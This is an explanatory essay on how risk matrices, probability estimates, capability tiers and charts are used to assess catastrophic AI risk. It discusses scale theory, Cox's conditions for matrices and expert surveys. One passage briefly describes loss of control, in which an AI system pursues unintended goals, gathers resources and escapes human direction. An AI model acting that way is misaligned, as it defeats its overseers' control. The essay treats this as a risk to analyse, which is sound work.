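# Risk matrices, probability estimates, capability tiers and phase diagrams in reasoning about AI risk

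## What these frameworks are and how to judge them

People who assess the dangers of artificial intelligence have few accident statistics to work from, because the accidents that worry them most have not happened, so they rely on judgment. Some use a risk matrix, a grid that gives each risk a priority rating based on its likelihood and severity categories. Others state a single probability of catastrophe. AI companies assign their models to numbered levels of capability, and writers on the future of AI draw charts whose regions stand for different outcomes. These are all quasi-quantitative frameworks, which express judgments as numbers, ranks, levels or positions on a chart without a measurement procedure that fixes what they mean. Companies use them when deciding whether to release a model, and regulators have begun to ask for them.

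### One hazard in four forms

AI companies can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, and the code offers "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high" as one acceptable format. A company might give that rating to the risk that someone uses its AI model to help cause a large outbreak of disease. The rating would usefully keep probability and severity separate, but it wouldn't show how large either is. "Unlikely" might mean one chance in twenty or one in twenty thousand, over a year or over the life of the model.

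A percentage gives the size of a probability. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how probable it is that humans cause an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. That figure applies to a defined event and date, but it doesn't distinguish an outbreak that kills 100,000 people from one that kills 100 million. It also covers laboratory leaks and attacks in which AI played no part. The median doesn't show how widely the forecasts varied. A quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less, and a quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

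The figure also depends heavily on what the forecaster assumes. In the survey behind *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if the experts assumed that large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) had gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

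Companies more often use a capability level. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, judged that its model Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 in chemical and biological ability. A model at this level could give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wanted to make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. These levels describe what a model can do, but leave out how many people want such a weapon, how many of them would get past the safeguards, and how many others would die.

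*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which gives models a Capability Score and a Safety Score in each of four domains, including biological risk. Plotting one score against the other makes each model a point on a chart. Some models lie on what Concordia AI calls the Risk Pareto Frontier, which means that no other model is both more capable and less safe. The chart shows how a model's capability relates to its safeguards and how the model compares with its rivals. But the scores have no unit that an outsider would recognise, so nobody can read a number of deaths or a probability off the chart.

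None of these versions can be calculated from another, and they don't all describe the same thing. The percentage covers the whole world in 2028, including all its models, laboratories and would-be attackers. The level and the point describe a single model, and the cell describes the harm that could come from that model.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, such as Mythos 5.1. Regulators need a more precise threshold, and the EU set one at more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. Every frontier model exceeded it in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, loosely define catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. This includes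 human extinction. Much of the discussion concerns misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm, by making weapons or attacking computer systems. OpenAI, for instance, labels a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a high-level goal. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI (2026) placed at this level. The other main worry is loss of control, where a highly capable system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, gathers resources and eventually escapes human direction. Koessler and Schuett add structural risks, which arise from interacting economic and political forces, as when competition leads companies to cut corners on safety.

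### Risk and expected loss

Specialists do not agree on what "risk" means. Aven (2010) lists several definitions in use, among them the expected loss, a measure of the probability and severity of adverse effects, and the combination of an event's probability with its consequences. The definition that makes it easiest to see what a framework leaves out comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They split the matter into three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answer is a list of scenarios:

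R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage it would do. The risk is the entire list. Without the probabilities, the list describes only a hazard. In their example, the ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on the *Queen Elizabeth*.

Expected loss boils the list down to one number. An analyst multiplies each probability by its damage and adds up the results:

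E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N

The table does this for an imaginary AI system with three scenarios, of which at most one can happen in a year.

| Scenario | Deaths | Probability per year | Expected deaths per year | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local accident | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 1.101% |
| Regional disaster | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.101% |
| Global catastrophe | 10,000,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 0.001% |

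The expected loss is 110.1 deaths a year, though no actual year will have that number of deaths. About 91% of it comes from the global catastrophe, which is also the scenario anyone would know least about. If the analyst got that probability wrong by a factor of ten, and it should have been 0.01%, the total rises to 1,010.1. The same tenfold error in the first row raises it only to 111.0. So when catastrophes are on the list, the expected loss is about as reliable as the least reliable estimate used to calculate it.

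Kaplan and Garrick find it misleading to call risk "probability times consequence". A one-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths and a one-in-ten chance of a hundred deaths both come to ten expected deaths, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. They prefer a full curve giving the probability of reaching or passing each amount of damage, as in the last column of the table. The outbreak forecast of 0.3% is close to a single point on such a curve. They also propose adding a row, "other", with its own probability, for scenarios nobody has thought of. That row would be hard to fill in for a technology as new as frontier AI, but leaving it out amounts to giving those scenarios a probability of zero.

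Expected loss is still a useful summary. Someone dividing a budget among forty risks needs to rank them, and curves that cross one another do not give a ranking. But like any summary, expected loss leaves out detail, and it requires inputs that can be meaningfully multiplied.

### Which numbers can be multiplied

Whether multiplication makes sense depends on the kind of scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales into four kinds by how one can change the numbers without losing the information in them. On a nominal scale, numbers are only names, so anyone may swap them freely. A list that codes misuse as 1 and loss of control as 2 is nominal. An ordinal scale gives only order. Level 4 is above level 2 but not twice as much, and any relabelling that keeps the order is harmless. On an interval scale, such as calendar dates, equal differences mean equal amounts,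 but the zero is a convention. A forecaster can say that one AI milestone will come five years after another, but it makes no sense to call the year 2040 some percentage "more" than 2030. A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as many" is meaningful. Numbers of deaths and probabilities are both on ratio scales. Stevens held that only a ratio scale allows every ordinary statistical operation.

If a company rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two, a risk A with likelihood 2 and severity 4 scores 8, and a risk B with 3 for both scores 9, so B ranks higher. But the severity scale is ordinal, so the company could just as well have numbered its five categories 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is one of the options included in Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021). Risk A would then score 2 × 8 = 16 and risk B would score 3 × 4 = 12, so A would rank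 higher even though neither risk has changed. A result that depends on an arbitrary choice of labels carries no information about the risks, and in this sense the product of ordinal scores is meaningless. The practice is still common. Krisper's example is failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method whose users multiply a severity rank from 1 to 10 by other ranks to get a "risk priority number".

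The arithmetic can work if the categories are tied to real quantities. If each step up stands for ten times the probability on one scale and ten times the deaths on the other, the ranks behave like logarithms, and *adding* them corresponds to multiplying the quantities underneath. Risks A and B then both score 6, which means they are about equal, to within the width of a category. But the company has to fix the categories first, and that requires the numerical estimates it was using ranks to avoid.

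Stevens was less strict than some of his followers. He granted that researchers who average ordinal data often get fruitful results, and that a ban would probably serve no good purpose. This concession helps little with catastrophic risk, because he also held that the error grows as the steps on the scale become more unequal, and severity categories may have to range from a handful of deaths to billions. Statisticians have also attacked the typology itself. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that its users ignore old criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis.

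The type of scale can also depend on what someone takes the number to measure. A model that answers 80 of 100 test questions has answered twice as many as one that answers 40, but it is not necessarily twice as dangerous. The score is on a ratio scale as a count of answers, and on an ordinal scale at best as an indicator of danger.

Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a degree of belief and define its numbers using a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Giving an event a probability of 0.3% means being as confident that it will happen as you would be of drawing one of three specified coupons blindfolded. A bare probability of AI catastrophe still belongs among the quasi-quantitative frameworks, because this definition doesn't establish what counts as "catastrophe" or how anyone should arrive at 0.3%.

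### Three jobs and four tests

A person may use one of these devices to clarify her own beliefs. An organisation may use it to make a decision, such as whether to release a model. Several parties, such as a company, a regulator and an outside tester, may use it as a common reference so that they know they mean the same thing. A device can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of loss of control within ten years at 2%. To reach that number she had to define loss of control, and she may have noticed that she had been picturing only one way for it to happen. The exercise helped her even if the number is poor, but the number fails as a common reference if her colleague's 0.01% rests on another definition. A capability level can work as a common reference even when it gives no estimate of the risk. Two companies and a regulator may agree on what CB-1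 means and which safeguards go with it, though none of them could say how many deaths those safeguards prevent.

The EU code (Samwald and colleagues) in effect treats estimating a risk and deciding whether it is acceptable as separate jobs. For estimates, it accepts almost any format, down to a single word such as "moderate". For decisions, it generally requires measurable tiers that companies define in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It is hard to serve every purpose with one format, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the problem of presenting an estimate so that people can use it in a decision and still see its uncertainty.

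Four tests help to tell whether a device is fit for the job that someone has given it.

1. **Does it preserve the order and rough size of risks?** "Rough" can be generous here, say to within a factor of ten. A device fails through rank reversal if it gives the smaller of two risks the higher rating, and through range compression if it gives the same rating to risks of very different size. This matters most to anyone who has to set priorities.

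2. **Do different people read it the same way?** A common reference depends on this. The test concerns meaning, and people who pass it may still disagree about the facts. The outbreak forecasters differed by a factor of two hundred, yet each of them could know exactly what another meant by 1%. Two assessors who both write "unlikely" may agree only on the word.

3. **Could evidence show an entry to be wrong?** After their first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to building a virus. Among those with access to LLMs from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it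 alone and nine raised it, and the median went from 0.3% to 0.2%. So evidence can move such an entry. Refuting it is harder, because a 2028 without an outbreak would fit 0.3% and 0.003% almost equally well.

4. **Would a different entry change what anyone does?** In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a model in the green zone is suitable for routine release with monitoring, one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and for one in the red zone development or release has to stop. On paper, at least, the colour matters. A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% changes nothing until someone has said which probability would be too high. Aviation regulators in the United States have done that. As Ziosi and colleagues report, the limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour, so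 an estimate of two in a billion has consequences for the aircraft.

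## Risk matrices

To use a risk matrix, a team lists what could go wrong, chooses a likelihood category and a severity category for each item, and reads the priority rating from the cell where the two categories meet. In the oil and gas industry, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a green cell generally means the risk is acceptable, a yellow cell means the team should monitor the risk and reduce it if possible, and a red cell means the team has to act. The most common size is five by five, though some companies use three by three or eight by eight.

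Someone has to choose the boundaries between a risk matrix's categories and the colours of its cells before anyone enters a risk. There is no scientific method for choosing the boundaries, and many people take them from their company's best-practice documents.

### Three hazards on one grid

Even a small grid for disasters shows how much depends on those choices. This one divides probability at 1% and 10%, and deaths at 1,000 and 100,000. The letters mark three imaginary hazards.

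| | Under 1,000 deaths | 1,000 to 100,000 deaths | Over 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Over 10%** | Medium | Medium | High (C) |
| **1% to 10%** | Low | Medium (B) | Medium |
| **Under 1%** | Low | Low | Medium (A) |

| Hazard | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | 90 million | 810,000 | Medium |
| B | 2% | 2,000 | 40 | Medium |
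| C | 11% | 110,000 | 12,100 | High |

A and B get the same rating, although A's expected loss is about 20,000 times B's, which is an example of range compression. C gets a higher rating than A, although A's expected loss is 67 times C's. Because of this rank reversal, a team that dealt with its higher-rated risks first would spend its money on C before A. Expected loss isn't the only possible measure, but giving extra weight to very large disasters would put A even further ahead.

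The reversal happens because the top severity category has no upper limit. If it stopped at 1 million deaths, the expected loss in A's cell could be at most 1% × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths. C's cell starts at 10% × 100,000 = 10,000, so no hazard in A's cell could have a larger expected loss than one in C's. Without that cap, the only limit is the number of people alive, about 8 billion, so the expected loss in A's cell can reach 80 million deaths, which is 8,000 times the minimum for C's cell.

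A building firm could use such a grid for years without noticing the problem, because even its worst accident would barely reach the top category. Catastrophic AI risks all belong in that category, whether they would kill a few hundred thousand people or everyone. A company that considers them unlikely will put them all in A's cell, so they will all get the same rating, which will be lower than that of some likelier but far smaller dangers.

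More columns would help. If both scales went up in tenfold steps, and the team added the two ranks instead of using colours, A and C would tie. The ranking could still be wrong, but the team would know by how much. Two hazards with the same total could differ by almost a factor of 100, and hazards with neighbouring totals could be in the wrong order by almost a factor of ten.

The three-by-three grid is also a poor guide to which risks to reduce. Cutting A's probability from 0.9% to 0.09% would reduce the expected loss by 729,000 deaths but leave A in the same cell. Cutting C's probability from 11% to 9.9% would reduce the expected loss by 1,210 deaths and move C from high risk to medium. A manager who has to report how many high risks remain therefore has a reason to work on C.

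### Cox's conditions

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, studied the mathematics of risk matrices in general and found the same faults, range compression and rank reversal. He concluded that the categories alone are not enough to allocate resources effectively. He also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

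The fraction is small because the colours reliably show which of two hazards is larger only when one is red and the other green. Two hazards of the same colour are tied, and a yellow hazard may be larger than a red one or smaller than a green one. If two hazards are placed uniformly at random on a three-by-three grid with one red cell and five green ones, the chance that one is red and the other green is about 12% (2 × 1/9 × 5/9).

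Cox then set out three conditions a matrix must meet to be at least minimally reliable. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post for project managers on the blog Eight to Late, explains them using a grid where probability and severity both run from 0 to 1 and risk is their product.

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
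- **Betweenness:** when likelihood and severity rise together, a risk can't pass from green to red without going through a colour in between.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox demands it only for red and green.

Weak consistency means that a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. Points with the same risk form a curve that slopes downwards, because a higher severity makes up for a lower probability. The edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve cuts across them. Suppose a green cell lies immediately to the left of a red one, with the boundary at a severity of 0.67. A hazard with severity 0.66 and probability 0.6 is green and has a risk of 0.40. A hazard with severity 0.68 and probability 0.4 is red but has a risk of only 0.27, which violates weak consistency.

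The bottom row and the left column also cannot contain a red cell, because every cell there includes some risks close to zero, which are smaller than many of the risks in the green bottom-left corner. A matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

The other two conditions rule out most of the remaining colourings. Together, the three conditions make the left column and bottom row green, and keep red out of the second column and the second row from the bottom. That leaves one possible colouring for a three-by-three grid in three colours, with five green cells, three yellow and one red at the top right. A four-by-four grid also has only one, with seven green cells, five yellow and four red. On a five-by-five grid, red can appear only in the nine cells at the top right.

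This pattern would rate hazard A even less accurately, because its cell would turn green. Green is defensible if both scales run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, since a risk in the bottom right cell then can't exceed 1/3 × 1 = 0.33, and the red cell starts at 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. But if severity has no upper limit, neither does the risk in the bottom right cell. That cell then contains risks of millions of expected deaths, so it can't be green, and risks close to zero, so it can't be red. It has to be yellow, and the team learns almost nothing from that rating.

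The grid with A, B and C satisfies weak consistency, since its low cells stay below 1,000 expected deaths and its high cell starts at 10,000. The condition doesn't prevent the reversal because it doesn't cover yellow cells. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel point out in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* that Cox meant yellow mainly to keep red and green apart. But people in the oil industry use it to mean a medium-sized risk.

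### When the worst hazards are the least likely

Cox's most alarming result is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for hazards whose probability falls as their severity rises. He showed this with a two-by-two grid on which all the hazards lie on a downward-sloping line.

A risk matrix can order hazards less accurately than random guessing. One example is a matrix that divides both scales at 0.5, applied to hazards whose probability equals 0.75 minus their severity. A hazard with severity 0.6 and probability 0.15 is high on one scale and low on the other, so it gets a medium rating, and its risk (probability times severity) is 0.09. A hazard with severity 0.4 and probability 0.35 is low on both scales, so it gets a low rating, but its risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard on this line has a risk below 0.125 and every low one has a risk of at least 0.125, so the matrix puts any two hazards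 with different ratings in the wrong order.

Real hazards don't lie on such a neat line, but Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect the general pattern to be common because risk managers have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare. They tested a matrix on 12 infections that a blood transfusion might pass on, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, yet the matrix never rated a smaller risk above a larger one. Range compression did occur, as risks in the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers got a rank reversal only when they added four invented data points that fitted the trend of the real ones.

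This was a fairly easy test, so the result is only partly reassuring. None of the 12 infections was both serious and frequent enough for a high rating. The scales also went up in tenfold steps, which limits the errors. The researchers assigned the severity values themselves, from 10 to 100,000, so the "true" risks depended partly on the same judgments as the matrix. But they had observed frequencies for nearly all the infections, while an AI company that puts the probability of a catastrophe under 1% has no such record to check its estimate against.

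### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Engineers who recommend matrices don't seem to follow Cox's rules. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched a library of petroleum engineering papers and found 30 examples, published since 2000, that promoted matrices as a best practice and showed one in use. All 30 broke at least one of the rules. In eight, a yellow cell could hold a larger expected loss than the red ones, the same error that affects A and C. The reviewers picked papers that promote matrices, so their count doesn't measure how well oil companies manage their risks.

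One example, adapted from an article on drilling, has three possible mishaps. The risk matrix ranks each mishap on two scales, each with six ranks, and a common practice is to multiply the mishap's two ranks.

| Mishap | Probability | Cost | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Trouble controlling the well | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
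| Blowout | 5% | over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

If 6 is the worst rank, so that higher scores mean greater risk, the blowout ranks as the least serious of the three mishaps. The top loss category again has no upper limit, so a loss of $20 million is treated the same as one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo blowout of 2010. Even a $250 million blowout would have an expected loss of $12.5 million, about six times the maximum for either of the other mishaps.

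Five of the 30 papers number their ranks the other way round, with 1 as the worst. Under that numbering, the blowout moves from last place to first, though nothing about the well has changed. According to JPT, the reviewers found that a small change in the ranges that define the categories could also cause a large change in the order of priorities.

### How people read a matrix

Many people read risk matrices but never build one. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people read them in two online experiments with 2,699 participants. The experiments used matrices modelled on the UK's National Risk Register, the government's list of emergencies the country might face. The register has five likelihood bands, with cuts at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, each five times the one below, and five impact levels on an ordinal scale.

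In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw imaginary flood risks either on one of three grids or in a short paragraph. They then answered 18 questions comparing the risks, such as which of two risks the local government had reduced the most. People with the standard grid averaged 7.60 correct answers and people with the text averaged 7.21, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only one grid clearly beat the text, with an average of 7.75. Its cells grew larger towards the top right to suggest that the steps between levels were growing too.

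The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels. Some participants saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times as great as the one before. The average score was 7.61 with the ordinary labels and 10.39 with the new ones. The new labels make it easy to work out how many times more likely one risk is than another, but the improvement remained when the researchers left out questions about this.

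That improvement is not evidence for the grid, because both averages include people who saw only text. With the new labels and a separate key, readers of the text scored 10.91 and readers of the standard grid scored 10.32. The grids did better than text on an overall score that included some simpler questions, where the standard grid scored 13.99 out of 24 and text scored 12.90. So a grid may help a little, and sensible labels help a good deal more. Even with the better labels, people got about 40% of the comparisons wrong, and they never had to consider more than two risks at a time. Most had never used a matrix before, so professionals might do better.

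The new labels suit the register's likelihood scale, where the bands increase about fivefold, but they are harder to justify for impact. Unless someone has defined "catastrophic" as five times as bad as "significant", a label of 625 turns a ranking into a ratio without evidence. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers could make a rough assessment look more precise than it is, but they think vague language is a greater risk.

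*Which risk should I fix?*, by Sutherland and Protopopescu, reports that the 2020 edition of the register adopted the grid with growing cells. They also found that people were biased towards actions that moved a risk from one colour to another. The bias was most common among highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use matrices. The same temptation would lead a manager to work on C instead of A. Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

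### A panel of 272 experts on AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used likelihood and severity more carefully than most matrices do. They asked 272 experts about 24 risks between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may change their minds. Each expert rated severity only for risks in their own area.

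For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected over the next five years. An expert who was unsure could therefore spread the points out and did not have to pick a single cell. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy. If organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the panel on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome. These were the five with the highest average severity:

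| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The study is most convincing when it compares the same risk across two scenarios. The experts also rated each risk assuming that organisations and governments would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it, and the average severity fell for all 24 risks. The probability of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and to 7% for competitive dynamics. Because the same people rated both scenarios on the same scale, many of the scale's faults affect both figures equally. However, the experts may have imagined quite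 different policies, which would weaken the comparison.

Comparisons between risks are less reliable. The panel probably thought a catastrophe was more likely from dangerous capabilities than from false information, since the two intervals barely overlap. But the intervals for the first four risks overlap so much that their order means little. The group of experts also varied from risk to risk, ranging in size from 34 to 163, so a difference between two risks could partly reflect who rated them.

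The severity averages are a poor basis for ranking risks because the five levels are only ordinal. A risk certain to kill between one and 99 people would average 3. A risk with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic would also average 3, even though a catastrophe of more than a million deaths would bring its expected death toll above 500,000. In the table, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities have the same average severity, but their probabilities of catastrophe differ by about five percentage points.

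The probabilities avoid that problem, but the top category is again open-ended. Assuming pragmatic efforts, the panel gave weapons and cyberattacks the same 12% chance of catastrophe as environmental harm. One expert might have been thinking of $100 billion in damage and another of a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions, since both would count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. So two risks with the same percentage could differ as much as A and C.

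Adding the percentages together would also be a mistake, because the risks overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, that could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The researchers didn't ask for the probability that at least one of the 24 risks would lead to catastrophe. They use 10% only as a reference level, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's website, lists the count of 18 first among its findings and adds that most established frameworks would call such a probability intolerable. A government could reasonably use the study as a reason to examine all 18 risks, but not to decide which to tackle first.

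### The case for keeping matrices

People who defend risk matrices often value the meeting that produces the ratings more than the ratings themselves. Talbot (2018) writes that matrices promote robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. He adds that they keep workshop participants on track and draw attention to the biggest risks. Vatanpour and colleagues report that ISO, the international standards body, lists ease of use and quick ranking among the strengths of matrices.

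Risk matrices could plausibly help by getting people to discuss risks. Even Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel concede in a footnote that a matrix may be better than doing nothing, but they add that any approach that gets people talking about risks will help. They found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions about risk. The experiments by Sutherland and colleagues can't show whether matrices help through discussion, because their participants worked alone. A fair test would compare teams that use a matrix with teams that discuss the same hazards and write down a rough range for each one.

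The discussion also doesn't always seem to lead people to the same answer. ISO lists significant variation between raters as a limitation, and Cox notes that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. Smith (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, found evidence in industry data that people push likelihood ratings towards the middle of the scale and systematically raise their ratings of consequences. If so, a team might agree on a cell because its members share these biases, and an unlikely catastrophe could look like a fairly ordinary risk.

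Talbot also objects that the critics judge matrices by poor examples. He says the only table of consequences in Cox's article is an inferior one, and that Cox himself called for using matrices with caution and careful explanation, not for abolishing them. A better design, with tenfold steps and no open-ended top category, would avoid the worst errors in the example with A, B and C. But to use that matrix, a team would need the numerical estimates that ranks were meant to make unnecessary, and it could simply multiply those estimates instead.

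Putting a hazard in the "under 1%" row of a matrix requires a probability estimate, even if nobody writes it down, which weakens the argument that matrices suit poor data. Suppose a team thinks the probability of some AI catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. That range covers all three rows of the grid, but the team has to choose one, and later readers of the matrix won't see the team's uncertainty. Writing "0.1% to 20%" shows that uncertainty and requires no more data.

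Krisper would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods, while Vatanpour and colleagues would let them inform decisions but not determine them. Keeping matrices in that limited role seems reasonable for a first sorting of everyday hazards, since a team can recheck anything that seems misplaced. It is harder to defend for AI catastrophes, because a team that sorts them on an ordinary grid may never re-examine the largest ones.

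## Verbal risk ratings and the precision of numbers

An organisation can stop using a risk matrix but keep its verbal ratings, concluding simply that a risk is "low". The word seems more modest than a percentage because it doesn't imply that the risk was measured. Whether it is safer depends on how readers interpret it and whether the digits of a percentage carry information that the word omits.

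### What readers take a word to mean

In 1951 American intelligence officers concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favour, so they disagreed about whether an attack was more likely than not.

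Kent wanted to tie each phrase to a number. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" 75%, give or take about 12, and "almost certainly not" 7%, give or take about 5. Colleagues whom he called the poets resisted, because they thought numbers implied more knowledge than anyone could have about such matters. US intelligence agencies eventually adopted an official scale that ties seven terms to numerical ranges, and so did the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarises climate research. The two scales don't match. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the US scale, which uses that term for chances from 5% to 20%, but "unlikely" on the IPCC scale, which keeps "very unlikely" for chances below 10%.

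Readers often misinterpret verbal probability terms even when a published scale defines them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. The answers varied widely and often fell outside the official ranges, even among people who had the IPCC's conversion table to hand. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the exercise with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*. Readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They typically took "very likely", officially more than 90%, to mean something nearer 70%. When the researchers printed the range beside the term in each sentence, readers came closer to the official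 meanings and distinguished the terms better, though many answers still fell outside the range.

Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, found that people read the same probability word as a higher number when the outcome was more severe. So a company that calls a catastrophe "unlikely" may alarm some readers more than it intends, while a specialist reads the same word as reassurance.

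The official scales also have almost no terms for small probabilities, which is a drawback when rating AI catastrophes. The lowest American term covers 1% to 5%, and the lowest IPCC term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything under 1%. Most of the outbreak forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected would fall under that IPCC term, however far apart they were.

### When digits are excess

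Critics usually object that a figure such as 0.3% is falsely precise, meaning that it is stated more finely than the evidence can support. This objection can be vague, but researchers can test it by rounding many forecasts whose outcomes are known and checking whether they become less accurate. If they don't, the digits removed were excess.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) ran this test in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a US government forecasting tournament on world politics between 2011 and 2015. They sorted the percentages into coarser bins based on how analysts usually express probability, including the seven official terms, and replaced each forecast with its bin's value. They then scored the rounded forecasts against what happened.

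A common score for this purpose is the Brier score. In its simplest form it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from the event's own uncertainty, so nobody can avoid it. The second is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability, so it is also the penalty for rounding. The table shows the rounding penalty for an imaginary forecaster whose probabilities are always right and spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with each forecast rounded to the midpoint of its bin.

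| Forecasts reported as | Average Brier score | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Exact percentages | 0.167 | |
| Seven equal bins | 0.168 | 1% |
| Three equal bins | 0.176 | 6% |
| Two equal bins | 0.188 | 12.5% |

Rounding this forecaster's estimates to seven well-chosen categories loses very little accuracy, while rounding them to "probable" or "improbable" loses a fair amount. Real forecasters make errors, and if the last digits of their estimates were only noise, rounding would not reduce accuracy and might even improve it.

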